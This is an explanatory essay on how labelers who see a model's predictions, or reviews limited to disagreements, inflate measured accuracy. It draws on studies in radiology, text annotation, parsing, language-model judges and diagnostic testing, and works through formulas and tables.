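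The same software helped the novices find real aneurysms. Their sensitivity rose from 0.69 to 1.00, and their specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, although the drop in specificity was not statistically significant. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and specificity did not change. The software probably improved the labels overall, but it also made them less independent of its predictions.

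Some labels may have moved toward the prediction without the labelers changing their minds. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it. Novices also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false marks, compared with nine without the software. In a hospital, those recommendations would have led to new scans, so a prediction that influences a labeler's judgment can also change the evidence collected afterward.

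In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 participants, 54 of them students and the rest qualified radiographers, each looked at three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand from a pool of 21. They committed to an answer before seeing any AI output, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and then saw its prediction with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

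When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points, from 49.2% to 62.6%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, from 62.3% to 57.5%, and among students by 9.6 points. Only the rise was statistically significant. Participants gave their first answers image by image but their last answer for the whole examination, so seeing the remaining images may also have changed some minds.

A model that is right 12 times in 21 is weak evidence. If it disagreed with an annotator who held odds of 4 to 1 on their own answer, those odds would fall only to 3 to 1, so a participant who knew the AI's record would rarely have had reason to switch. Students nevertheless reported changing their minds after the AI's verdict in 32.7% of their responses, and radiographers in 19.3%. The participants did not know the AI's record but saw its stated confidence, which was 99.3% on one of its wrong answers. Anyone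 who believed that number would have been right to switch, by the benchmark.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, tried to find out why readers change their ratings. Ten radiology residents rated mammograms of 223 breasts, then rated them again four weeks later while able to see the AI's output and their own first ratings. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). When the AI's category differed from their own, they presumably adopted it at a higher rate than this, since the 2,230 readings include those in which the resident and the AI already agreed.

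Whenever the residents changed a rating or their confidence in it, they had to choose a reason: the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, they trusted the AI over their first judgment, or something else. A resident who sees an overlooked finding has new evidence from the image and could defend the label without mentioning the AI, while one who trusts the AI has only the prediction to support the change. Both kinds of label count as confirmed when scoring the model, and both might have been different if the AI's output had been hidden. The residents never did a second reading without AI, so they might have made some of the changes anyway.

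### When the model flags nothing

An AI also makes a prediction when it leaves a scan unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

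Taken at face value, those medians mean readers missed a little under half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. The effect is larger than any Kim and colleagues saw among experienced readers, and the errors are ones of omission. The readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They handled false marks well, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes their specificity as good.

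A plausible explanation is that an experienced reader can inspect a marked vessel and dismiss it within seconds, but the absence of a mark gives no reason to look anywhere in particular. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening. But this influence would be especially hard to notice in hospital records, because the model and the report would agree that nothing is there.

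### Physicians and wrong advice from language models

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

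The group offered advice with errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. For naming the correct diagnosis first, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. If those scores average all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average effect on those three was about twice as large. Physicians could also ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted it.

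Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group that worked without advice. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* partly fills the first gap by describing a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

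The effect may depend little on whether the advice comes from a model or a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, seeing a second radiologist's opinion would compromise a label much as seeing a model's prediction would.

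### Attitudes, effort and pay

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,784 online annotators. The task was to find greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value "according to the AI", and asked if the value was correct. The researchers had in fact written the values, and they knew the right answers from earlier expert annotation. Every annotator saw ten tables. The scores below come from the last seven, four with a wrong value and three with a right one.

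Three features of the task varied at random among annotators. Half of the annotators had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the annotators and all correct for the rest. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for ranking in the top tenth for accuracy.

The bonus made no meaningful difference, which is some evidence against low effort as the main cause of the errors, but it was small and most annotators could expect not to win it. Having to type in a value reduced the number of corrections, so effort had some influence. Annotators who had to do so were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct values. This difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

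Three wrong suggestions in a row did not change how annotators treated the next seven. A labeler following the benchmark would have trusted the AI less after three errors, if they noticed the errors. Beck and colleagues suggest that annotators either already held firm beliefs about AI or judged each table on its own.

A week earlier, 1,230 of the annotators had reported their attitudes toward AI in a survey. Those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Annotators with a favorable view of AI accepted more wrong values and were less accurate overall. This is a correlation, and people who dislike AI may differ in other ways that make them careful with tables. In a small mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, researchers tried to change radiologists' attitudes before they read the mammograms and found no significant difference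 between the groups.

The kind of error mattered more than any of the experimental changes. Annotators caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could not recognize without understanding the annotation rules. People seem to accept wrong predictions mostly where they could not easily have found the answer themselves, which is also where a project most needs an independent label. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how many of the 69% that annotators missed would have been wrong anyway.

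### Rejecting correct predictions

The opposite error is rejecting a prediction one should have accepted. Psychologists call the general tendency *algorithm aversion*. According to a Medical Economics report on an essay by medical researchers, roughly 75% of studies on the topic find this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

For one table in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the AI's value was correct, but only 21% of annotators accepted it. Seeing that it was correct required knowledge of two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity. The lack of knowledge that leads people to accept wrong values can evidently also lead them to reject correct ones.

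In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians would have scored much higher if they had adopted GPT-4's own answers. They may have dismissed correct suggestions, but they may also have written poor prompts and never seen those answers. Goh and colleagues did not test these explanations.

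A labeler who ignores every prediction makes avoidable mistakes, but their labels remain independent of the predictions, so q stays flat and seeing the predictions doesn't bias the model's score. If a labeler distrusts the model and becomes less willing to report a finding because the model has marked it, q slopes downward and the model scores worse than it would against blind labels. The experiments on wrong suggestions suggest that labelers more often move toward the prediction, but in a project with skeptical labelers they could move away from it.

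### Language models as labelers

Many developers now use language models to grade the output of other models. To test whether an earlier score sways these graders, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Each model scored every text many times, sometimes with no background information and sometimes with a note that the text was a revision and had supposedly earned a certain score before. The earlier score was random and always below 4, the threshold for acceptance.

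Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note was present, and the eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear change. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of texts that reached the acceptance threshold fell by 22 percentage points.

The models were not told that the earlier scores were random, so some change in their own scores was reasonable. But the size of a reasonable change would depend on the earlier score: a 0.5 should lower a judge's score much more than a 3.9. When Kapetanovic and colleagues examined a few combinations of model and task, they found that most of the change came from the presence of the note and relatively little from the number in it. The models may have been responding partly to being told that the text was a revision on a later attempt. Since every earlier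 score was low, the experiment also did not test whether a high one would have raised the new scores.

A second test used categories instead of scores, on data from a company's own classification system, and treated human labels as the truth. Showing the model a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10.18% of correct judgments to the wrong label. The second figure is the rate at which the model adopted wrong labels, and it is close to the one in ten that raised the diagnostic odds ratio by about 30% in the worked table. Telling a model to disregard the note improved accuracy on the company's data but did not reduce the shift in scores. Asking it to reason step by step did not reduce the shift either.

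Replacing human labelers with models does not restore independence if the models can still see the prediction, but it does make the dependence easier to measure. Unlike a person, who cannot forget a prediction on request, a model retains no information from one call to the next unless someone includes it in the input. A developer can therefore have the model label the same case as many times as necessary, with the prediction shown, hidden or reversed, and estimate q(p) for that case directly.

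## Accuracy scores computed on labels made with the model's help

Anyone who knows the adoption rate can work out how much confirmed labels raise a model's accuracy score. Let a be the share of cases in which the model's answer matches a blind label, and let d be the adoption rate. Labelers who see the model's answers first still match it in the cases where they would have matched it anyway, which make up a share a of the total. In the remaining 1 − a they would have disagreed, and they now take the model's answer in a share d of those. So

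measured accuracy = a + (1 − a)d.

In the worked table of 200 patients, the test matched 75% of the blind labels, and readers adopted its answer in half of the other cases. The formula gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5%, the same as the accuracy computed from the confirmed labels in the table, (80 + 95)/200.

The model's apparent error rate falls by a fraction d, the adoption rate, so weaker models gain more percentage points of accuracy. With an adoption rate of 40%, a model that matches 60% of blind labels scores 76%, and one that matches 95% scores 97%.

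### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that a labeler who would have chosen the model's answer without seeing it still chooses it after seeing it. If the labeler switches to a different answer in a share r of those cases, the first term becomes a(1 − r).

It also assumes that the blind and confirmed labels come from similar labelers who take equal care over the same cases, and that nobody re-checks only the disputed items, which would raise the score further. The score must be the plain share of matching answers. Sensitivity, specificity and F1 also rise when labelers adopt a model's answers, but how much depends on whether they adopt mostly positive or mostly negative answers.

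The value d is an average over all the cases in which labelers would have disagreed, and the adoption rate can differ from case to case, so it is risky to reuse a value of d from one project in another. If a developer improves the model, for example, the easy disagreements may disappear first, and labelers may behave differently on those that remain.

Agreement with blind labels is an imperfect measure of accuracy because blind labels also contain mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 95% of yes-or-no cases, blind labelers are right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. The model then matches only 86% of the blind labels, which understates its accuracy. If labelers who see the model's prediction adopt it in 50% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the score rises to 93%, which is closer to the truth. If this adoption rate is 80%, the score rises to 97.2%, which is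 too high. It is impossible to tell from confirmed labels alone whether the score is too low or too high. A score of 90% on confirmed labels corresponds to 89% on blind labels if the adoption rate is 10%, but to 80% if the rate is 50%.

### Two parsers and three sets of labels

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on parsers that fits the formula well. A parser is a program that analyzes the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation, such as subject or object. People often make the reference labels for parsers by correcting a parser's output.

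The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and two parsers, Turbo and RBG. Five students with months of experience in this kind of annotation produced three sets of labels. For the human-based set, one student labeled each sentence from scratch and a second reviewed the result. For the other two sets, one student corrected Turbo's output and another corrected RBG's. Students were randomly assigned to these jobs for each sentence, and the reviewers did not know whether the labels they were correcting came from a person or a parser.

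The table shows the percentage of words in each set for which each parser got both the link and the relation right.

| Labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

For Turbo, a is 82.29% and the measured accuracy on its own corrected output is 89.16%, so

d = (89.16 − 82.29) / (100 − 82.29) = 6.87 / 17.71 = 39%.

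For RBG, d is 32%. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, d is 49% with both sets of tools. Part-of-speech scores rose by only about two points because the tools already matched more than 95% of the human-based labels.

These are net figures. If seeing Turbo's output had also led reviewers to abandon 2% of the answers they would have shared with it, the adoption rate would be 48%. The rates might also be higher in an ordinary project, because these students were unusually experienced, which Berzak and colleagues expected to weaken anchoring, and the form required them to edit every line, even to approve it.

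*Validation of Varian's SmartAdapt® deformable image registration algorithm for clinical application* compared software-drawn outlines for radiotherapy with outlines that doctors had edited from the software's version or drawn again themselves. The software's outlines overlapped significantly more with the edited outlines than with the redrawn ones. Some of that difference may come from ordinary variation when a doctor draws the same outline twice.

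### Distorted rankings

The two parsers were practically tied on the human-based labels. Turbo led by 4.30 points on labels corrected from its own output, and RBG led by 3.45 points on labels corrected from its own. Evaluating on only one corrected set would have shown a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on which set was used.

Scoring a model on labels made with a different model's suggestions removed only part of the inflation in this experiment. RBG gained 2.81 points on the labels corrected from Turbo's output, about half of what it gained on labels corrected from its own output. Turbo gained 2.13 points on the labels corrected from RBG's output, about a third of what it gained on labels corrected from its own.

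This happened because the parsers made some of the same mistakes. When a reviewer adopts Turbo's answer, RBG gains a match if it gave the same answer and loses one if it gave the answer the reviewer would otherwise have chosen. RBG gained more matches than it lost. Both parsers were trained on the same collection of sentences, and they agreed with each other on 87% of words, more than either agreed with the human-based labels.

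Language models also seem to differ from human judgment in many of the same ways. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that they agree more with one another than with manual labels. Showing annotators one language model's suggestions would therefore probably raise the scores of others. A model with unusual mistakes could score lower, because annotators who adopt the suggestions might replace labels that matched its predictions with ones that don't.

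### Language model suggestions for a subjective task

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the inflation for language models on a task with few clear right answers. They recruited 410 online annotators to tag quotes from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about the pandemic and 20 possible tags, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five annotators tagged each quote, and a tag counted as correct if at least three chose it.

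One group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions in one of three formats: a plain list headed "Suggested tags", the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or options already highlighted on the form. Another group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1 70B. Schroeder and colleagues also again compared no suggestions with GPT-4's plain list, using 200 quotes from Boston and a different set of tags.

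GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the blind labels, and Llama's was 0.44. Each model averaged 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its own suggestions as a plain list. For a tag about trust in community organizations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

The formula doesn't apply to F1, but Schroeder and colleagues also report the share of GPT-4's suggested tags that a majority of annotators chose. It was 40% when annotators worked blind and 81–87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on the format. So a net 68–78% of the suggested tags that a majority working blind would have left out ended up in the labels.

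Each annotator may have been less easily swayed than that. Majority voting cancels mistakes that annotators make independently, but it amplifies an influence they all share. Suppose each of five annotators would choose a certain tag with probability 40% without seeing the model's suggestion. At least three would choose it 32% of the time. Now suppose the suggestion persuades half of those who would have left the tag out, so that each annotator chooses it with probability 70%. At least three would then choose it 84% of the time. The adoption rate is 50% for individuals but 76% for the majority label.

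The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about New Yorkers. Annotators applied the tag for people who based health decisions on data to four quotes when labeling blind and to 19 after seeing GPT-4's list. A researcher using the second set of labels might conclude that data was a common motive for getting vaccinated.

Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 seconds per quote with highlighted options and 78 seconds with GPT-4's plain list, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions. Those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for some of the extra time. They reported more confidence in their answers but did no better or worse on questions that tested basic understanding of the task.

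This experiment shows that the labels depended strongly on the suggestions, but it can't establish which labels were better. The annotators were not experts, and their agreement on the tags without suggestions was low to moderate, so an F1 of 0.47 may understate how well GPT-4 did. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the models may have used some tags in a different sense than the annotators did, in which case the suggestions changed what the tags measured.

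### Why agreement between annotators rises

Projects often check their labels by measuring how often annotators agree. This works reasonably well if annotators label independently, because people who make different mistakes seldom agree on a wrong answer. When annotators all see the same prediction, they can agree by following it, even when it is wrong.

In the New York data, the five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested tags when they worked without seeing the suggestions. When the tags were already highlighted, they unanimously chose 38%. Someone who saw only the second figure might attribute the agreement to clearer instructions or unusually skilled annotators.

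Agreement between annotators can rise even when their accuracy doesn't. Suppose two annotators and a model are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, with independent mistakes. Working blind, the annotators agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. If each annotator sees the model's answer and, independently of the other, adopts it half the time when they would have disagreed with it, they agree on 76% of cases, but each is still right on 80%.

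| | Share of cases | Each annotator is right | The annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| Model wrong | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| All cases | 100% | 80% | 76% |

Agreement between the two annotators has risen from 68% to 76%, but each is still right 80% of the time. If both had adopted all of the model's answers, they would agree on every case and still be right on only 80%.

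Statistics that correct for chance don't solve this problem. Cohen's kappa, a common one, subtracts the agreement expected if annotators answered at random but gave each answer as often as they usually do. The suggestions haven't changed those frequencies, so kappa still rises here, from 0.36 to 0.52 if half of the cases are positive.

Beck and colleagues, whose experiment used tables from company reports, warn that many studies reporting good quality from assisted labeling measured quality by agreement. They also cite earlier work in which the mistakes in assisted labels were more systematic than those in labels made by hand. This affects accuracy scores because random mistakes tend to lower every model's score, while mistakes copied from one model raise that model's score.

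### The case for showing suggestions

The best-known evidence in favor of assistance comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English labeled for grammar. In their 1993 paper on the project, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz describe an experiment in which four annotators with graduate training in linguistics labeled parts of speech from scratch in some texts and corrected a program's labels in others.

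| | From scratch | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Disagreement with a benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The annotators may have disagreed less only because they saw the same suggestions. The comparison with the benchmark, a carefully hand-corrected version of the same texts, is better evidence that the labels improved.

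Correcting a program's labels may improve annotators' accuracy less than it seems to. In *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990), every annotator first labeled four texts by hand and then corrected the program's labels on four different texts. The annotators may have improved with practice, and the second four texts may have been easier. The program's unedited output differed from the benchmark on 9.6% of words in the first four texts and 7.8% in the second four. Its error rate was about a fifth lower on the second four, and the annotators' own error rate was about a quarter lower. Easier texts could explain much of the gain in accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain why the work took half the time.

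Even if correcting the program's output improved the labels, they would have been a poor test of that program. Its output matched the benchmark on 92.2% of words in the corrected texts. If every mistake left in the corrected labels came from the program, it would have scored 96.2% against those labels.

Berzak and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about quality. For each sentence, the student who had not worked on it compared the three sets of labels wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from. The students preferred the human-based labels to those corrected from Turbo's output in 62–64% of the disagreements, and to those corrected from RBG's output in 57–61%. All the preferences were statistically significant except the one for parts of speech in RBG's set.

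The loss of quality came mainly from mistakes that only one parser made. Judges preferred the human-based label 74–85% of the time when a reviewer had approved an answer that the other parser did not give, but only 52–58% of the time when both parsers had given the approved answer. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the answers on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. This could save time without much loss of quality, but the labels still wouldn't be independent of the parsers, because any shared mistakes that reviewers approved would be scored as correct.

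Part of the conflict with the Penn Treebank result may come from how each experiment produced its unassisted labels. One person labeled each text by hand in the Penn experiment, but in the parser experiment a second person reviewed the human-based labels, so the judges compared two people's work with one person's corrections. An extra review probably helps. In a separate test, Berzak and colleagues had pairs of students label 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and independent reviews raised agreement on the grammatical links and relations from 88.3% to 90.3%.

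Other projects have found assistance worthwhile. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of task as Berzak and colleagues, with a highly accurate parser. It found that correcting the parser's output was faster and more consistent than labeling by hand, with no loss of quality. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* found that people marking identifying details in pathology reports also worked faster with suggestions, with little difference in quality. The paper cautions that a different tool could have made quality worse.

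In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's judgments about the emotions in 40 short texts and agreed with it 70–80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they kept the answers visible for the remaining 160 texts. Even a slight fall can reflect a noticeable adoption rate. For example, if agreement was 75% with the answers visible and 72% without them, the adoption rate d would be 11%. With two annotators and 40 texts, a difference of that size would also be hard to distinguish from chance.

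### A pilot study with ambiguous videos

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2026), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo tested AI suggestions on a task where people can reasonably disagree. Eighteen volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each as normal or abnormal. Each person labeled five videos with suggested segments and five without. The suggestions cut the average time per video by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds.

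To look for a shift toward the model, the researchers combined the labels from all six people who worked on each video into a consensus. They measured how well each person's labels matched it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without. In another version of the paper, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (2025), they concluded that suggestions "do not distort user judgment". The 2026 abstract reports only that they observed no large overall shift away from the consensus.

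This is a weak test because three of the six people behind each consensus had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions shifted those three people's labels in the same direction, the consensus would have shifted too. A comparison with the consensus of the three unassisted people would be more informative, as would a comparison of each group's labels with the suggestions.

Two other results suggest that the labels did change. People with suggestions agreed more with one another (0.67 against 0.62), and their segments formed tighter groups when measured with an image model (average score 0.41 against 0.28). The suggestions came from grouping video frames with a model of the same family, so one would expect this if people kept many of the suggested segments. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but think the suggestions mostly standardized the labels by reducing arbitrary differences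 in where people placed boundaries. That is plausible and would be harmless for many uses, but the labels would still favor that model if someone used them to score it.

### Which features of a task might matter

The ambiguity of the cases probably matters a good deal. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked people to classify objects in photographs, either with or without a proposed answer. The proposals came from other annotators, not a model, but people still tended to confirm them. The effect was clear in Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, and weak or absent in KITTI, which contains street scenes. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the difference to how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the categories are. This explanation fits the large effect in the community conversations, although the image collections also differ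 in other ways.

The accuracy of the suggestions might also explain some of the variation, since d applies only to disagreements and an accurate model leaves fewer of them. But it can't easily explain why the Penn Treebank and Berzak experiments differ. The part-of-speech taggers in the Berzak experiment matched over 95% of the human-based labels, while the Penn program matched only 90–92% of its benchmark. Yet judges in the Berzak experiment preferred the labels made without a program's help.

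The kind of mistake may matter more. About half of the Penn program's errors arose because its categories were coarser than the project's. For instance, it did not distinguish certain verb forms that annotators had to separate. People can learn to look for predictable mistakes like these, but a parser's mistakes on learners' essays may be plausible and scattered. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same annotators both kinds of error.

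Expertise may also matter. Online annotators may follow suggestions more readily than trained linguists, but the experiments with these groups also used different tasks and models. Schroeder and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether experts would have resisted the suggestions in their study. The students who corrected parser output had months of experience and still adopted about a third or more of the answers they would otherwise have rejected.

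## Checking only the cases where model and label disagree

A project can collect every label blind and still let the model's predictions influence its score. This happens when experts review finished labels only where they disagree with the model's predictions. The review looks like ordinary quality control, and with a good reviewer it makes the labels more accurate. But if the model and the label are wrong in the same way, nobody reviews the case, and the model's error still counts as a correct answer. The prediction acts through the evidence route here, because it determines which cases get another reading.

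### How much the score rises

Take a yes-or-no label and a reviewer who is always right. After the review, the model gets credit wherever it was right, because either the label already agreed with it or the reviewer changed the label to match. It also gets credit wherever it and the label were both wrong. So

measured accuracy = true accuracy + share of cases in which model and label were both wrong.

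With more than two possible answers, this share includes only cases where the model and the label give the same wrong answer, since the reviewer would see any case where their wrong answers differ.

Suppose the model and the blind labels are each right 90% of the time. Their errors might be independent, or both might be wrong on 5% of cases, perhaps because some images are hard for people and models alike.

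| | Independent errors | Errors together on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| Only the label wrong | 9% | 5% |
| Only the model wrong | 9% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Model's score before review | 82% | 90% |
| Model's score after review | 91% | 95% |

After the review, the model's accuracy score is too high by 1 point in the first column and by 5 in the second. The second column's score was exactly right before the review, because the shared errors that raised it were as common as the label errors that lowered it. The review brings the score closer to the truth only if the label alone is wrong more than twice as often as the label and model are both wrong.

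The score after the review is also a poor measure of how good the reviewer was. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every disagreement would be expected to side with the model in half of them, which again gives 91% and 95%. The results match exactly because the model and the labels are equally accurate here. But no reviewer can lower the score, because reviewing only the disagreements leaves every existing agreement in place.

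A reviewer who sees the model's answer may also be biased toward it. Let m be the share of cases in which only the model was wrong, and let d be the share of those cases in which the reviewer adopts the model's answer. This bias adds m × d to the score. With d at 40%, the scores rise to 94.6% and 97%. Hiding the model's answer from the reviewer removes this term but not the shared errors.

### The dispute over discrepant analysis

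Medical researchers call this practice *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) traces it back to at least 1984. It became popular for infections such as chlamydia, where the usual reference standard was to grow the bacteria in a culture. Culture almost never gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. Newer tests that detect bacterial DNA found some of the infections that culture missed, and these were counted as false positives. Researchers therefore ran a third test on the specimens where the first two disagreed, and changed the reference result if the third test contradicted it.

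Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that this makes sensitivity and specificity look too high even when the third test is perfect. He concluded that researchers should not use the method to evaluate a test. Other statisticians soon confirmed the bias algebraically.

Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that relying on culture alone could be worse. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) cite a hypothetical test with a true sensitivity of 98% that would appear to be only 67.1% sensitive because of errors in the reference test. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, compared the two approaches under conditions typical of chlamydia testing and found that discrepant analysis biased specificity only slightly, and generally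 less than culture did. Its sensitivity estimates were less dependable because they changed a great deal if culture produced even a few false positives. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that neither approach is always less biased.

A study by Wu and colleagues shows why checking only the disagreements mainly distorts sensitivity. They tested 324 people for chlamydia with culture, an antigen test and a DNA test. Measured against culture, the antigen test had a sensitivity of 87.0%. Using the DNA test to settle the ten disagreements raised this to 92.3%. But the DNA test was also positive for two of the 294 people who had tested negative on both other tests. When Alonzo and Pepe counted everyone with a positive culture or DNA test as infected, sensitivity was 82.8%. Missing two infections changes sensitivity noticeably when fewer than 30 people are infected, but it hardly affects specificity,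 which was 99.0% under both methods.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convened expert panels on the question in 1998, and the critics largely prevailed. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference, and tells manufacturers not to estimate accuracy from results revised in this way. The guidance is not legally binding.

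The guidance includes an example with 220 people. A new test and an imperfect reference test agree on 211 of them. A perfect third test agrees with the new test in eight of the nine disagreements, so the new test appears to be right in 219 cases, or 99.5%. Applying the perfect test to everyone shows that the new test was right in only 212, or 96.4%. Both tests were wrong about the other seven people. Six of the seven were missed infections, so the new test's true sensitivity was 86.3%, while checking only the disagreements implies 97.8%. The original agreement between the two tests, 95.9%, was much closer to the new test's true accuracy than the revised 99.5%.

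Some researchers still use the method. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* describes a chlamydia test for use in Fiji. The researchers ran a third test only when the new test and the reference disagreed, with the earlier results masked, and took the majority result. The masking guards against leaning toward the new test, but an infection missed by both the new test and the reference would still have counted as a correct negative.

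### Two medical image models

Mori, Kaji and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of dysplasia in bone marrow smear with convolutional neural network*, built a model to detect white blood cells with too few granules, a type of defect. Two experts labeled 1,797 cell images together. The engineers then showed doctors the images the model had "misclassified", along with its raw output. The doctors decided whether the model or the label was wrong and corrected the labels where needed, and the engineers retrained the model. The team repeated this over several rounds and named the procedure "Doctor in the loop".

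The doctors changed more than 10% of the labels that had initially differed from the model's prediction. The published accuracy of 97.2% is measured on the revised labels, so it could count as correct both errors shared by the model and the labels and cases in which the doctors deferred to the model. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that the review process was not independent and might have biased the labels.

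The effect on accuracy may have been modest. The number of cells labeled as defective rose from 125 to 134, so at least nine labels changed. If exactly nine did, all to match the model's final answer, the same predictions would have had an accuracy of 96.7% on the original labels. The positive predictive value would have fallen more, from 76.3% to 70.6%, because those nine cells would have counted as false alarms. But the doctors may have changed more than nine labels, and this calculation leaves out any errors they shared with the model.

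Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, ran a model on 736,083 retinal photographs from a Chinese screening program for eye damage caused by diabetes. Human graders had already labeled the photographs. Ophthalmologists then reviewed a random sample of only those photographs where the model and the label disagreed, without seeing either answer.

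| Model and label | Photographs | Reviewed | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model negative, label positive | 9,339 | 880 | 560 (63.6%) |
| Model positive, label negative | 57,886 | 2,710 | 140 (5.2%) |
| Both positive | 36,401 | 0 | Unknown |
| Both negative | 632,457 | 0 | Unknown |

Wang and colleagues applied these error rates to all the disagreements, and the model's estimated sensitivity rose from 79.6% to 92.1%. They attributed most of the gap between its laboratory and real-world sensitivity to errors in the human labels. The sample is good evidence that many of the model's apparent misses were mistakes by graders. But the new sensitivity also depends on how many of the 632,457 photographs that the model and the graders both called negative showed disease. If 1% of them did, the sensitivity would fall back to about 80%.

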